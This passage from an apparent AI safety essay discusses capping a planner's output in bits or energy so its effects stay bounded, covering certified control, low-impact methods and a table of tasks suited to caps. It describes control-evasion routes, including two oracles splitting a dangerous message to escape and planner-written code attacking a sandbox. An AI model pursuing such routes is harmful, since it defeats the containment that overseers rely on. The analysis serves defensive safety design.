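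*Certified Control* offers some evidence that better gates are possible. It argues that the usual safety monitor is inadequate for autonomous vehicles. It proposes instead that the main controller supply evidence that each action is safe, and that a small monitor only check that evidence. The paper reports tests of this design on obstacle detection and lane following, in simulation and on a physical racecar, but these tests were much simpler than driving in a city.

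In the discussion of *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the system would have to recognize everything it doesn't know. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if a stated list of assumptions is true. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they shorten the list. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his essay to match.

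By that measure, physical caps are progress, since they replace many assumptions about how a room behaves with a few about its boundary and contents. Dietterich also warned that assumptions can become false over time. Budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover tend to make complex systems more dangerous, and an inventory of solvents stays accurate only if someone keeps updating it.

### Getting more from a low-impact system

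A cap that makes p_hidden small enough may also prevent the planner from doing much. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to let a low-impact system have one large effect that people want.

Designers can exempt the system's message from the impact penalty. The penalty then discourages every other kind of influence, so all the remaining risk lies in the message. This is like sealing the boundary around a planner except for one port and metering what passes through it.

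They can also make the penalty depend on success. Suppose the system recommends one of 1,000 shares, and a random choice would name the best performer one time in 1,000. To avoid the penalty, the system has to make the world in which its advice succeeds resemble the world in which a lucky random choice succeeds. It can make success likely instead of rare, but it gets no credit for a success that doesn't resemble a lucky one. The random choice serves as the harmless source, and naming one of 1,000 shares takes about 10 bits, the same as naming a compound.

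Their most inventive proposal uses two systems to aim a laser at an asteroid. Each supplies one coordinate, and its impact is measured as if the other system were switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both systems are in fact switched on, so the laser hits. The method fails if either system can detect that the other is running. It also relies on people wanting the combined effect, since two oracles that each held half of a dangerous message could use the same arrangement to escape.

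All three methods need designers to say precisely which large effect they want. That is easier than listing everything they don't want, but it is hard to do for a general assistant, which gets a new request every few seconds.

### Which tasks leave room for a cap?

The table compares five kinds of task. The bit figures assume that the planner sends only its answer and that no information leaks by other routes.

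| Task | What the planner needs | What must be true of the surroundings | Room for a useful cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 1 bit | Neither answer is dangerous to act on | Usually |
| Choice from a vetted list of 1,024 | 10 bits | Every item is safe under all likely conditions | Yes, if the vetting is sound |
| Handling objects | 9.8 joules to lift each kilogram by a metre, and a few bits | Stored energy is small, or its triggers are above the cap | In a prepared space |
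| Long designs or code | About 24,000 bits a page, unless a proof leaves few choices | The specification rules out every harmful design | Rarely |
| Open-ended advice | Thousands of bits per answer | No message of that length can do serious harm | Almost never |

Yes-or-no questions fit best, as long as the cap covers the whole series of answers when their effects can combine.

When the task is handling objects, whether one limit can allow the work and still be safe depends most on the place. An arm that stacks wooden blocks in an empty cell needs about as much energy as one that moves flasks in a laboratory, but almost nothing in the cell can amplify a mistake. Companies can often prepare such a space, as they already do when they fence off a robot.

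When the planner writes code, engineers can sometimes limit what the finished program can use and send, instead of how much text the planner sends. They would run the program on a separate machine with limits on energy, network traffic and running time. A program that sorts laboratory records, for instance, might need to return only a list in a fixed format, however long the program itself is. The limits then have to hold against a program the planner designed, which could include code that attacks the machine's boundary.

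Advice is the hardest case because its value usually lies in details nobody could have listed beforehand. A chemist who asks why a reaction failed needs a few sentences of explanation, and even 100 words take several thousand bits in 8-bit code. At that length the counting bound rules nothing out, so any protection has to come from the chemist's judgement or from other checks on the answer.
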